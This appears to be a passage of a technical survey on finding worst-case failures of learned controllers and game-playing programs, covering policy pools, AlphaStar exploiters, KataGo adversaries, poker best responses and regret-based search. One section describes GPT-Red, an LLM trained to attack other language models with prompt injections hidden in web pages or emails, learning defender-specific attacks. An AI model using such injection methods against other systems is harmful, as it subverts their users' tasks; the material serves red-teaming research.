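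Retraining the adversary each time the weights change is expensive. Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, avoid this by learning a separate value function Q_k against each frozen opponent. Their method, Q-Mixing, then averages these functions using any weights the user chooses:

Q(s,d) = Σ_k b(k) Q_k(s,d)

With this method, testers could move from equal weights to 80% on controller 1 without further training. A classifier that estimates which opponent is present can update b during play.

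Smith and colleagues prove that the average is exact when there is only one state. Over a longer episode it is an approximation, because it accounts for what the player has learned so far but not for what it could still learn. For example, each Q_k comes from games in which the opponent's identity was known, so a tap is worth no more than doing nothing. Both have an average value of (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, so the adversary has no reason to prefer the tap.

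Q-Mixing was tested in a small grid soccer game against 860 mixtures of five frozen opponents. Across the mixtures, it did slightly better than a policy trained directly against the equal-weight pool with the same amount of experience, though its results varied slightly more. The paper calls the improvement incremental, and most mixtures in this game are easy to beat. The paper also computes the exact solution, which accounts for future changes in belief, but this requires a model of how the game unfolds against every opponent.

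Another approach is to train one network that takes the mixture weights as an input. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) does this in a card game where players bid for points. For randomly chosen weights, the network's return approached that of the exact best response.

### How testers build and sample a pool

The most convenient pool is a set of checkpoints from one training run, since developers usually have these already. Other pools take more resources to build but support broader conclusions.

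| Members of the pool | What differs between them | What a fault in every member suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from one run | Amount of training | Further training has not removed it |
| Runs with different random seeds | Initial weights and experience | The training method tends to produce it |
| Variants with one feature changed | That feature | The feature is not the cause |
| Independently developed programs | Most details | The general approach tends to produce it |

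Near-duplicates in the pool give a controller extra weight even when every policy is sampled equally. If a pool contained eight almost identical checkpoints of controller 1 and one copy each of controllers 2 and 3, equal sampling would give controller 1 80% of the weight, and the adversary would go back to the left push. A pool of fifty checkpoints saved close together may reveal little more than one checkpoint would.

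The simplest sampling rule is to draw each policy in the pool equally often. In fictitious self-play, a learner trains against an equal mixture of all its past policies. In two-player zero-sum games, the resulting mixture of policies converges to a Nash equilibrium. But the learner spends much of its time on old policies it already beats easily. Prioritised sampling instead draws each opponent in proportion to how often that opponent beats the learner.

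Each return in the table can be read as the number of episodes out of ten in which the controller survives. An adversary that relies on the left push loses to the three controllers 2, 9 and 9 times out of ten, so prioritised sampling gives them weights of 10%, 45% and 45%. Under these weights, the average return is 8.3 against the left push and 4.55 against the slippery start, so the adversary switches to the slippery start. The weights then become nearly equal (36%, 36% and 29%), and the slippery start remains the best response. Prioritised sampling thus steers the adversary toward shared flaws, much as deliberately raising the weight of the strongest members would.

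The best-known use of both ideas is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained it in a league of twelve learning agents. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which contained almost 900 of these copies after 44 days. The agents had three different roles:

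- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained to beat everyone. They played against the frozen copies, with prioritised sampling, and against themselves.
- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, in order to find faults in those particular policies.
- Six league exploiters played against the frozen copies of all the agents, again with prioritised sampling, in order to find weaknesses common to the whole league.

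A main exploiter searches for something like the left push, and a league exploiter for something like the slippery start. Only the league exploiters trained against a pool of frozen policies, although the pool kept growing. The main exploiters trained against policies that were still learning, whereas each exploiter in the later design by Bairamian and colleagues has a single frozen target.

Neither type of exploiter has to be a good all-round player. DeepMind (2019) compares them to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat every opponent. Vinyals and colleagues also periodically reset the exploiters to a policy trained only to imitate human games. This encouraged variety, because a restarted exploiter could quickly find a new specialist strategy, even if that strategy was easy to beat.

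A smaller experiment, with one map and one pairing of races, suggests that the two types of exploiter found different weaknesses. Main agents trained without exploiters had an Elo rating (a measure of strength calculated from game results) of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The last gain of 131 points corresponds to winning about 68% of games against agents trained with only main exploiters. The league exploiters should have added little if they had only found the same weaknesses as the main exploiters. This evidence is indirect, though, because the main agents might also have improved simply by facing a wider range of opponents.

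Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, later gave exploiters specific goals. They report that this made the exploiters much better at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the whole league.

### Do attacks transfer from one policy to another?

KataGo is good for testing whether different policies share their faults, because its developers published checkpoints from its entire training history. Wang and colleagues found that attacks often worked much better on the checkpoint they were trained against than on others.

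The first adversary, which won by getting KataGo to pass too early, began training against checkpoint 127, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. It then moved through four later checkpoints to the final version. For much of this time, it won more than 90% of its games against both checkpoint 127 and the final version when neither searched ahead. As it kept training against the final version, its win rate against checkpoint 127 dropped to about 22%. The drop was not because checkpoint 127 was hard to beat, since without search it lost every test game to an opponent that played random legal moves.

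The adversary trained against opponents in sequence, so once it had moved on from checkpoint 127, nothing rewarded it for still being able to beat that checkpoint. In a pool, the adversary would have kept facing checkpoint 127, and prioritised sampling would have selected that checkpoint more often as the adversary got worse against it.

Wang and colleagues also trained one adversary against checkpoint 127 and another against the final version, then tested both on each target. Each adversary did better against the target it had trained on, however much search the target used. So the adversary trained on the final version did worse against checkpoint 127, even though checkpoint 127 is the weaker player.

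The adversary that captures rings of stones transferred better to other checkpoints. After learning to beat the final version, it also did well against checkpoint 127, but not against the much earlier checkpoint 39. The amount of training may not be the only reason, because the networks also differ in size. Checkpoint 39 has 6 blocks of layers, checkpoint 127 has 20, and the final version has 40.

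Testing an adversary against variants of the same checkpoint can show where a fault comes from. The ring adversary trained against the version of KataGo with the added rule on passing, but it beat the version without the rule just as reliably, so the rule did not cause the weakness to rings. Another adversary, which started its training from an early KataGo checkpoint, learned to set up a standoff in which whichever player moves first loses stones. The version with the rule was not allowed to pass, so it had to move and lost the stones. The same adversary lost to the version without the rule, so the rule caused this fault. Testing only the version with the rule could not have shown this.

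Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share KataGo's weakness, since people have beaten both programs with the ring adversary's strategy. The adversary itself won only a few percent of its games against them, so its win rates alone understate how vulnerable they are.

Even a few percent is notable, because the best human players almost never beat either program. Both ran with enough search to win most games against KataGo at 128 visits per move, a level that Wang and colleagues estimate to be superhuman. A successful transfer is good evidence of a shared flaw, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the second policy is sound, so testers should train a new adversary against that policy before drawing that conclusion.

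### Separate best responses to successive checkpoints

Testers can also train a new adversary against each member of a pool, which shows how exploitability changes during training. Dewey and colleagues did this with the Liar's Poker program Solly. They trained a separate adversary for each checkpoint and each seat at the three-player table, each for a million steps.

As Solly trained, the adversaries' winnings fell from about 1.0 units per round to about 0.25. An adversary that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. For checkpoints trained for at least 5 million steps, winnings were about the same in all three seats, so Solly's remaining weakness did not depend on who bid first.

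A separate test in the two-player game shows why such adversaries are useful even when strong human opponents are available. Solly lost about $12 per 100 hands to a trained best response, with a standard error of $3 over 1,000 hands. Against elite human players it lost about $4 per 100 hands, with a standard error of $10 over 100 hands, which were too few to show whether Solly had a weakness.

The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 probably reflects a real improvement, but these scores are lower bounds. Each adversary had the same amount of training, so if the faults of later checkpoints are harder to find, the adversaries may have missed more of them. The scores also do not show whether the late checkpoints retain part of the early checkpoints' fault or have a new one. To find out, testers would have to run each adversary against the other checkpoints, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

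### An attacker trained against many language models

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a large language model that OpenAI trained to attack another large language model with prompt injections. These are instructions hidden in material that the other model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an email. The attacker earns a reward if the other model, called the defender, follows the hidden instruction. The defender earns a reward for resisting and finishing its original task.

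In an early training run, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a pool of nine frozen defenders. They then replayed the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned different attacks for different defenders. In the main training method, however, the defenders learn at the same time as the attacker, so GPT-Red is not a best response to a fixed pool. For the finished attacker, OpenAI drew the defenders from a suite of its past models, up to GPT-5.5.

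One would expect this outcome when an adversary can find out which policy it faces. GPT-Red can try attacks on the defender and see how it responds before submitting a final version, and these trials do not count toward its reward. They serve the same purpose as the tap in the earlier example. With these trials, a pool rewards the attacker for learning to find each defender's individual weakness, so the attacker does not need a weakness that all the defenders share.

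In preliminary experiments, an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a defender that did not learn. These attackers did better against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to repeat one type of attack. When both sides trained together, later versions of the attacker did better against nearly all versions of the defender. Unlike the KataGo adversary, they did not lose their ability to beat earlier opponents.

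Wallace and colleagues don't give detailed figures for several of these comparisons, so it is hard to judge how much of the benefit comes from the number of defenders and how much from letting them learn. Some attacks collected during GPT-Red's training also worked on OpenAI models outside its set of opponents, more often on the older ones. Those models come from the same developer and probably share much of their training, so this is closer to transfer between KataGo checkpoints than between independently built Go programs.

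## How far can a local worst case be from the global one?

An attacker that settles on one narrow class of attacks, as some did in the GPT-Red experiments, has found a local worst case, the worst outcome in the part of the problem it searched. The global worst case is the worst outcome over all allowed adversaries and whole episodes, and it can be much worse. A search can miss it if the adversary looks only one step ahead, searches only near its starting point, or stops training at parameters that no small change would improve.

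Each search returns one of the adversaries that the testers allow, so the exploitability it measures is only a lower bound on the true value. Even an adversary that does nothing gives a lower bound, so being a lower bound does not limit how far the measurement can fall below the true value.

### Looking one step ahead

As in the earlier ledge example, a one-step attack can choose the wrong first push, which makes the measured exploitability too low. Suppose a controller earns 10 when not attacked, and an adversary can push it twice, with two options for the first push.

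| First push | Cost now | Most the second push can cost | Controller's final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Attack B, which leaves the robot on a ledge | 1 | 8 | 1 |

An adversary that assumes no later attack picks A and leaves the controller with 6, while the best response picks B and leaves it with 1. If the best possible controller could guarantee 9, testers using the first adversary would measure an exploitability of 3, but the true value is 8.

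How well a one-step attack works depends on how accurately it estimates later losses. The adversary picks B if it estimates that the ledge will make the controller lose more than 3 later, but if it estimates that loss at 2, it goes back to A.

### Local best response in poker

Local best response (LBR) is a well-known one-step attack in poker research. Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced it in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* for heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise by any number of chips. The version played in the annual computer poker competition has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response.

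The strongest bots in that competition play a near-equilibrium strategy computed for a smaller version of the game. Their developers make the game smaller by grouping similar hands together and allowing only a few bet sizes. During play, the bot matches each real situation to the most similar one in the smaller game.

LBR plays against a frozen bot and can look up how likely the bot is to take each action with each possible hand. On its turn, it does the following.

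1. Update b(h), the probability that the bot holds hand h, by Bayes' rule after each of the bot's actions, just as an adversary would when facing an unknown member of a policy pool.
2. Compute w, the chance of winning if both players only check or call from here on. (To check is to call when there is no bet to match.)
3. Estimate the gain from calling, where P is the pot and c is the cost of the call: U(call) = wP − (1 − w)c.
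4. For each bet size x, compute f, the chance that the bot folds, and w′, the chance of beating the hands that would not fold. Then U(x) = fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + x) − (1 − w′)(c + x)].
5. Take the option with the highest estimate, or fold if no estimate is above zero.

For example, suppose the pot is 100 chips, there is no bet to match, and LBR wins 40% of the time if both players check. Checking is worth 40 chips. If LBR bets 100, the bot folds half the time, and LBR beats the remaining hands 30% of the time. The bet is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 45, so LBR bets.

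Steps 3 and 4 assume that nobody bets again after this action, much as the adversary that picks A assumes no second push. But LBR's winnings come from real hands played by the rules, so their average cannot exceed the best response's, apart from sampling error.

Lisý and Bowling measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A bot that folds every hand loses 750. The top three bots in the 2016 competition were separated by less than 24 in their one-on-one matches. The table shows how much LBR won from three competition bots, and from a fourth bot that tells every hand apart but can only fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. In rounds where LBR was not allowed to choose, it always checked or called.

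| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Four-action bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Each figure comes from 100,000 hands, with a 95% margin of error of at most 152. Even after subtracting the margin of error, every competition bot could lose more than 3,180 per hand, over four times what it would lose by folding every time. These losses are only a lower bound on the worst case, but they are large enough that even a crude adversary was sufficient to show that the bots are highly exploitable.

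The table also shows how crude LBR is. More options can never hurt a best response, which can ignore the extra ones. Yet LBR won 1,048 from Hyperborean when it could only fold or call, and 619 when it could also choose among 56 bet sizes. Timbers and colleagues list this among the problems with the method. Lisý and Bowling attribute it to LBR betting too early, which either commits its chips before it sees the later cards or makes the bot fold before the bot has put much money in the pot. When LBR had to wait until the last two rounds to bet, its winnings rose from 619 to 5,062.

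Against a bot that always calls, LBR bets too early. The best response is to wait for the last card and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this wins about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR wins 34 because it bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, even if later cards may reverse it. It wins 49 when it can bet only in the last two rounds, and the full 50 when it can bet only in the last round.

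The four-action bot is the best example of why a failed attack shouldn't be trusted as evidence of safety. LBR lost 536 per hand when it could use only the bot's own bet sizes, which made the bot look safe. A full best response with the same bet sizes wins 90, so LBR fell 626 short. When Lisý and Bowling gave LBR 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403. The bot had no prepared reply to most of these bets and treated each as the nearest size in its own set. With only four unfamiliar sizes (the minimum bet and two, four and eight times the pot) and the all-in bet, LBR still won 1,849.

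The figure of 90 was the exact worst case only among adversaries that kept to the bot's own bet sizes. Even an exact result can be as misleading as a poor search over a wide set of adversaries if it covers only a narrow set.

### Searching near a starting point

In many searches, the adversary starts with one initial state or one sequence of pushes, alters it slightly, keeps the change if the controller's return falls, and stops when no small change lowers the return further. The result depends on the starting point. The RedVLA search, for example, moved its object about a centimetre per round for at most ten rounds, so it could not have reached any worse position 30 cm away.

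The usual remedy is to restart from random points. Suppose that the deepest failure region covers 2% of starting states, and that a search beginning anywhere in the region reaches the worst failure. The chance that at least one of n random restarts finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

The probability of finding the region is 0.64 with 50 restarts and 0.95 with 150. If the region covers only 0.1% of starting states, 50 restarts find it with probability 0.05, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. The same calculation applies to random testing, but local search still helps because the states from which it reaches a failure usually outnumber those in which the controller fails straight away.

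Testers do not know how large the region is, but they can check how often restarts end in the same failure. If 10 of 50 restarts each end in a failure that no other restart found, the chance that the next one finds a new failure is about 10/50, or 20%. Full agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, since 50 restarts have a 61% chance of missing a region that covers 1% of starting states.

### Weak exploits in Diplomacy

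A search over actions can be too narrow in the same way. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players secretly write orders for all their units and then reveal them at the same time. Each turn has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) attacked frozen policies for the version without negotiation. Its exploiter samples a small set of candidate orders for itself and several sets of orders for its six opponents. It plays each combination forward by one turn, scores the resulting positions with a value network, and chooses the candidate with the best average score.

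The exploiter can choose only from its candidate orders. Its value network also estimates outcomes as if the exploiter will return to normal play after this turn, so the exploiter can make the same mistake as the adversary that picks A.

Even so, the strongest exploiters scored 48% against six copies of the target policy, where an equally good player would score one-seventh, or about 14%. With seven players, this score is only a rough counterpart to exploitability in a two-player game. These exploiters drew candidates partly from the target policy and partly from a policy that imitates human players, and they used the target's own value network.

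Anthony and colleagues also wanted a test that relied less on the target and used only a few samples of its play. They took all the candidates from the imitation policy. The value function learned from the same human games was, in their words, "too weak", so they used one from a separate reinforcement-learning run. An exploiter with a poor value function misjudges where its orders lead, so it overlooks good attacks even when they are among its candidates.

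As the policies trained, they became less exploitable on the few-sample test, but the strongest exploit found hardly changed. A tester who ran only that weaker test might have concluded that training was removing the faults, when it may only have made them harder to find with a few samples.

### Training that stops at a local optimum

An adversary whose critic accounts for future attacks can, in principle, avoid the one-step mistake, but it may still learn to pick A. Suppose that making the robot fall off the ledge takes three pushes, each in the right one of four directions, and that the fall again reduces the controller's return by 8. An untrained adversary that reaches the ledge gets all three pushes right once in 64 attempts. On average, B then reduces the return by 1 + 8/64, or about 1.1, while A reduces it by 4.

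Training therefore makes A more likely. As the adversary picks A more often, it visits the ledge less often and learns less about pushing the robot off. B becomes the better choice only when the adversary gets the sequence right more than 3/8 of the time, and it may never practise enough to do so. It ends up always picking A, which leaves the controller with 6. Choosing B slightly more often would make the adversary weaker, so small changes to its parameters cannot move it away from this local worst case.

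A local worst case can be far from the global one even when training provably converges. MAGICS, which trains a robot's controller and a disturbance policy together, provably converges to a local minimax solution, instead of circling it forever, if it starts close enough to one. At such a solution, no small change to the disturbance policy would make it more damaging, and no small change to the controller would improve it once the disturbance policy had made a small adjustment in reply. The proof does not cover large changes, so a very different disturbance policy might still make the robot fail. It also does not guarantee that a given training run starts close enough for the proof to apply.

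### Learned best responses with search

Timbers and colleagues built an adversary that replaces LBR's fixed assumption about future betting with a trained network. Before each move, the adversary samples the opponent's hidden cards from the exact probabilities implied by the opponent's policy. It then explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions where it stops. The network trains on the results of each search and the outcome of the game.

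In two small games, this adversary could be compared with an exact best response. It recovered 94% to 97% of the true NashConv in Liar's Dice and 86% to 93% in Leduc poker. Against a player that moved at random in Leduc poker, it recovered 99.6% when it used a table with a separate entry for each state instead of a network. Nearly all of the shortfall against that player therefore came from the network's approximation of the values.

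A strong ordinary opponent can miss most of a policy's weakness. One tested policy had learned Leduc poker by standard reinforcement learning. A near-perfect player won 0.72 per game from it, only 30% of what a best response would win.

They also ran both adversaries against simple two-player Texas hold'em strategies whose true NashConv is known. The figures are in big blinds per game.

| Strategy under attack | True value | Learned adversary | LBR |
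|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Act at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

LBR did well against the player that always calls because LBR's assumption about the future is true of that player. Beating the random player takes several steps of planning, which LBR cannot do. Each method fell about a third short of the true value on one strategy, but the better of the two results was always within about 1% of the true value.

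In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, and attacked checkpoints from different stages of its training. The learned adversary beat the checkpoint with 50,000 training updates but not those with 100,000 or more. They believe the adversary never found a first way to win against the later checkpoints and so had nothing to learn from. Repeat runs gave similar results.

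We can infer little about the chess program from the adversary's failure to learn to beat it. The program was not very good. Its network alone could not beat the lowest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program, and with search added it beat level 5 but nothing higher, so stronger opponents were easy to find.

The same method worked in Go against a much stronger program. The adversary learned to exploit the way computers score the end of the game, much as the first attack on KataGo did. It succeeded however much search the program used, but took longer to find the weakness when the program searched more. An adversary's success can depend less on how good the controller is than on whether the adversary can find a first win by chance.

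### Attack settings that fail on a different controller

Testers usually have to choose many settings before they train an adversary, such as how fast its networks learn. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) checked whether settings that work well against one controller also work well against another. They trained simulated robots with six defences against false sensor readings, then attacked each defence with 432 versions of PA-AD, the attack that splits the adversary into a director and an actor. The versions covered every combination of six learning rates for the director's policy, six for its critic, two types of network unit, three levels of bonus for random choices, and two limits on the size of each update.

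For each defence, they listed the strongest 5% of the settings, about 22. They compared these lists in pairs, dividing the number of settings on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 with five settings in common would score 5/39, or 0.13. They report that the overlap was low, so settings that were strong against one defence often failed against another. A tester who tunes an adversary on one controller and reuses the settings on a second may conclude that the second is robust when the adversary is badly tuned.

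Some of the mismatch may be luck, since the same settings can produce a strong or a weak adversary depending on the random seed. Comparing two sets of runs against the same controller would have shown how much was due to luck. Either way, testers need many runs against each controller. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 adversaries per controller in their main tests, while the earlier studies they cite used between 30 and 216.

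Those tests included two other attacks, Robust Sarsa and SA-RL. Robust Sarsa looks only one step ahead, while SA-RL and PA-AD plan over the whole episode. Yet of the 18 combinations of six defences and three simulated robots, Robust Sarsa produced the lowest return in 10, SA-RL in 7 and PA-AD in 1. Some of the margins were tiny, but others were larger. For example, one controller for a two-legged walker had a return of 5,781 without an attack, 4,701 against the strongest SA-RL adversary, 3,736 against the strongest PA-AD adversary and 1,624 against Robust Sarsa.

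A perfect planner can do at least as well as any one-step attack, because it can always choose the same disturbances. So whenever Robust Sarsa clearly outperformed the planning adversaries, they had not reached the best response, even though testers had trained hundreds of them. Andam and colleagues also designed one of the six defences, which ranked as the most robust, but that does not affect this argument.

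### What narrows the gap

Restarts help when a search gets stuck near its starting point or a training run is unlucky, but they do not correct a wrong assumption. In the ledge example, 150 runs of the one-step adversary would all pick A. Restarting did not help in chess either, because no run got a first win.

Restarts can also take too much computing power. Training 50 adversaries like the one that beat KataGo would take about seven times as much as training KataGo. Andam and colleagues needed about 8,300 processor-hours per simulated robot to attack six defences. They tried to save computation by randomly sampling up to 56 settings for Robust Sarsa instead of trying every combination on a grid. No random sample found a stronger attack than the full grid, although the larger samples came closer.

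Using several different attack methods is often more effective than repeating one, because they are less likely to miss the same failures. Every attack gives a valid lower bound, so testers can keep the highest, provided they retest the adversary that achieved it on fresh episodes.

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching states that the adversary has rarely visited. It would keep the adversary returning to the ledge long enough to learn the three pushes. Testers have to leave the bonus out when they measure the finished adversary, since it rewards novelty rather than damage. If the adversary never wins, an easier first opponent may help more, as it did for the adversary that first trained against an early KataGo checkpoint. For chess, Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the adversary's network to predict the results of games that the target plays against itself, so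 that the network is not untrained when it first faces the target.

Search directly addresses the problem of short lookahead. When Timbers and colleagues tuned their adversary for card and dice games, the number of continuations it explored before each move had a very large effect, while most other settings made little difference. But search needs a simulator, and in games with hidden information it may also need the target's action probabilities. It also relies on estimated values wherever it stops, so a poor value function can still lead to bad moves.

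Only an exact solution removes the gap completely. In Leduc poker it is also much faster, since computing a best response takes about 30 microseconds and training the adversary takes 150 seconds. For larger games, solving a small version exactly can show whether an attack method works at all, but not whether it will work at full size, as the contrast between Leduc poker and chess shows. A similar check is possible in the full game, using simple strategies whose worst case is known, such as always calling.

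### How to report a failed attack

In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) also used LBR on a poker program trained by reinforcement learning. LBR lost to the program by about 336 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 40,000 hands. They acknowledge that this does not prove the program flawless, but they still credit it with low exploitability.

The result is some evidence of low exploitability, because LBR won against every competition bot in the 2016 tests, whatever options it had, but it does not justify the claim. LBR lost by even more, 536, to the four-action bot, then won 2,403 from the same bot when LBR could use other bet sizes. Li and colleagues do not say which bet sizes LBR could use when they report the result. They also propose training a best response by reinforcement learning but give no result for it.

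A report of a failed attack should let readers judge how hard the testers tried. It needs at least the following:

- what the adversary could do, including the size, type and timing of its disturbances
- which attack methods the testers used, with how many settings, random seeds and training steps, and whether they tuned them against this particular controller
- whether the controller's return was still falling when training stopped, and whether the adversary ever won a game or caused a failure
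- how the same adversary did against a controller with a known weakness, such as an early checkpoint
- the lowest return that any adversary achieved, measured on fresh episodes.

An average over all the adversaries can't replace the lowest return. When Andam and colleagues ranked five controllers by mean or median return across the 432 attacks, the top-ranked controller failed catastrophically under some attacks, while a lower-ranked one had no such failures. The average also depends on how many weak adversaries the testers included. If the minimum seems too sensitive to one unusual run, testers can also report the average over the worst 1% or 5% of adversaries.

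When an attack succeeds, the amount of training it needed also indicates how hard the flaw is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. But an adversary would learn to beat the program that resigns almost at once.

The value of the game is zero when the players alternate seats, so the formal result for the poker program in *OpenHoldem* is that its exploitability is at least −336. This bound holds for every poker strategy, because exploitability can never be negative.

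## When is a low-value state a real fault in the controller?

Attacks can also make a controller look worse than it is. The critic may give a low value to a state that the controller handles well, the state may be one that no controller could survive, or the disturbance may almost never happen outside the simulator. Each problem needs a different check.

### Errors in the critic

The lowest of a critic's many estimates tends to be too low, as does the lowest of many noisy averages. Suppose a controller would earn a return of 8 from each of 1,000 starting states, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 4.8 on average, although no state is worse than any other. With a million states it will be about 3.1, so searching more states makes the false fault look more severe.

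The errors also tend to be largest in unusual states, which is where adversaries search. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues measured these errors in the self-play program AlphaZero in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023). AlphaZero's network has one output that rates the available moves and another that predicts the game's result. Training penalises errors in each output but doesn't require the two to agree.

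Ordinary tic-tac-toe has few enough positions to check them all. AlphaZero learned to play it optimally, yet many of its predicted results were wrong, mostly in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. In some of these positions, the network chose the winning move while predicting a loss.

Grupen and colleagues then moved to tic-tac-toe on a 4x4 board and to Connect Four. They had a trained AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself and forced it to make the move to which it assigned the lowest probability, which led to positions that its training had probably skipped. They collected the endgame positions in which the squared prediction error was above 1. With a loss scored as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1, this means the network predicted a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one.

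| Game | Misjudged positions | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4x4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 |

An error of 2.63 is equivalent to scoring a won position at −0.62. In 4x4 tic-tac-toe, more than 10,000 positions received such estimates in each of three separately trained models, so retraining the critic from a new seed would not solve the problem.

Grupen and colleagues' results show that strong play is no evidence of an accurate value function, because AlphaZero's search ahead before each move can hide the network's mistakes. But they forced unlikely moves instead of minimising the value, so we cannot tell from their counts what share of an adversary's discoveries would be critic errors.

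Two changes to training reduced the errors: sometimes choosing moves with the value output, and adding rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions to the training data. On the misjudged positions, the average error fell by 55% in 4x4 tic-tac-toe and 45% in Connect Four, but it stayed above 1 in both. Testers can also use symmetry as a quick check, because if a critic gives different values to a position and its mirror image, at least one value is wrong.

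The more reliable check is to run the controller again from the suspicious state:

1. Reset the simulator to that state and restore the contents of the controller's memory, if it has one.
2. Run the frozen controller many times with new random seeds. If the critic estimates the return under attack, run the frozen adversary as well.
3. Compare the average return with the critic's estimate.

Suppose the critic estimates a return of 4.8 from a state, but 50 new episodes from that state average 7.9 with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2/√50, or about 0.28, which is too small to explain the gap, so the critic was wrong and the state is harmless. Testers should run the controller exactly as its users will, including any search, since search may correct the network's mistake.

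Rollouts from low-value states can reveal false alarms, but not dangerous states that the critic rates too highly. To find those, testers also need rollouts from states with ordinary or high estimates. These rollouts are unnecessary when the evidence is already a completed episode, as with the games that KataGo lost.

### States that no controller could handle

Even an accurate low value may not be the controller's fault. Consider two states:

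| State | Controller's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot already falling off a ledge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot standing on a loose stone | 3 | 9 | 6 |

An adversary that minimises the controller's value picks the ledge, where the value is 1, over the loose stone, where it is 3. But at the ledge the robot is already falling, and no controller could do better. If the adversary maximises regret instead, it picks the loose stone, where a better controller would collect 6 more.

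In symbols, with V* for the best possible return,

regret(s) = V*(s) − V^π(s)

Exploitability makes a similar correction for the whole game, and regret makes it for each state. The best possible policy used for comparison must have no more information than the controller, because almost any fall would look avoidable if that policy's inputs included the timing of the next push.

Testers seldom know V*, but they can replace it with the return of another policy, called a reference policy. If a reference policy collects 7 from the loose stone, the estimated regret is 4. Apart from sampling error, this estimate cannot exceed the true regret, which is 6 here. Success by any reference policy shows that the state can be handled, but a better policy might still succeed where every reference policy fails.

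### Finding avoidable mistakes in simulated football

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MADRID, a search method based on this estimate, and uses it to test TiZero, a program that plays 11-a-side football in a simulator. TiZero had trained for 45 days and beaten earlier learned programs by a large margin.

The 51 reference policies consisted of 48 checkpoints from TiZero's training and the simulator's three built-in bots. The checkpoints are a standard of comparison here, whereas in a policy pool they are the adversary's targets.

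MADRID chooses where the ball and the 20 outfield players start. Play lasts up to 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match, and stops at the first goal. A team scores 1 for a goal, −1 for conceding one and 0 otherwise. For a starting arrangement θ and reference policy π_R, the estimated regret is

V_θ(π_R against TiZero) − V_θ(TiZero against TiZero)

averaged over four repeats. An estimate of 1 can mean that the reference policy scored where TiZero did not, or that TiZero conceded where the reference policy did not. The highest possible value, 2, means that the reference policy scored every time and TiZero conceded every time.

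A search for the single highest regret might return thousands of versions of the same mistake. MADRID therefore divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and keeps the highest-regret arrangement in each cell for each reference policy.

1. Fill some of the cells with random arrangements.
2. Pick a stored arrangement and its reference policy, then move the ball and players slightly at random.
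3. Estimate TiZero's regret in the new arrangement.
4. Store the arrangement in the cell for its ball position if the cell is empty or if the new regret is higher than the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 5,000 iterations in total.

In random arrangements, the average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero is better than the reference policies. A nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero in about 90% of the arrangements that MADRID's search produced. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the other episodes ended without a goal. The search found high regret in every part of the pitch. A version that kept the grid but drew every new arrangement from scratch did nearly as well at first and then fell behind, so altering earlier arrangements helped.

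Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst cases and described 11 weaknesses. TiZero often passes to players who are clearly offside and sometimes shoots into its own goal. Its players always sprint, so they miss easy shots and are poor at stopping an opponent who walks with the ball. In some arrangements, the whole team runs back to defend while its only attacker has the ball near the opponent's goal. The reference policies often scored from the same starting positions, so TiZero's mistakes were avoidable.

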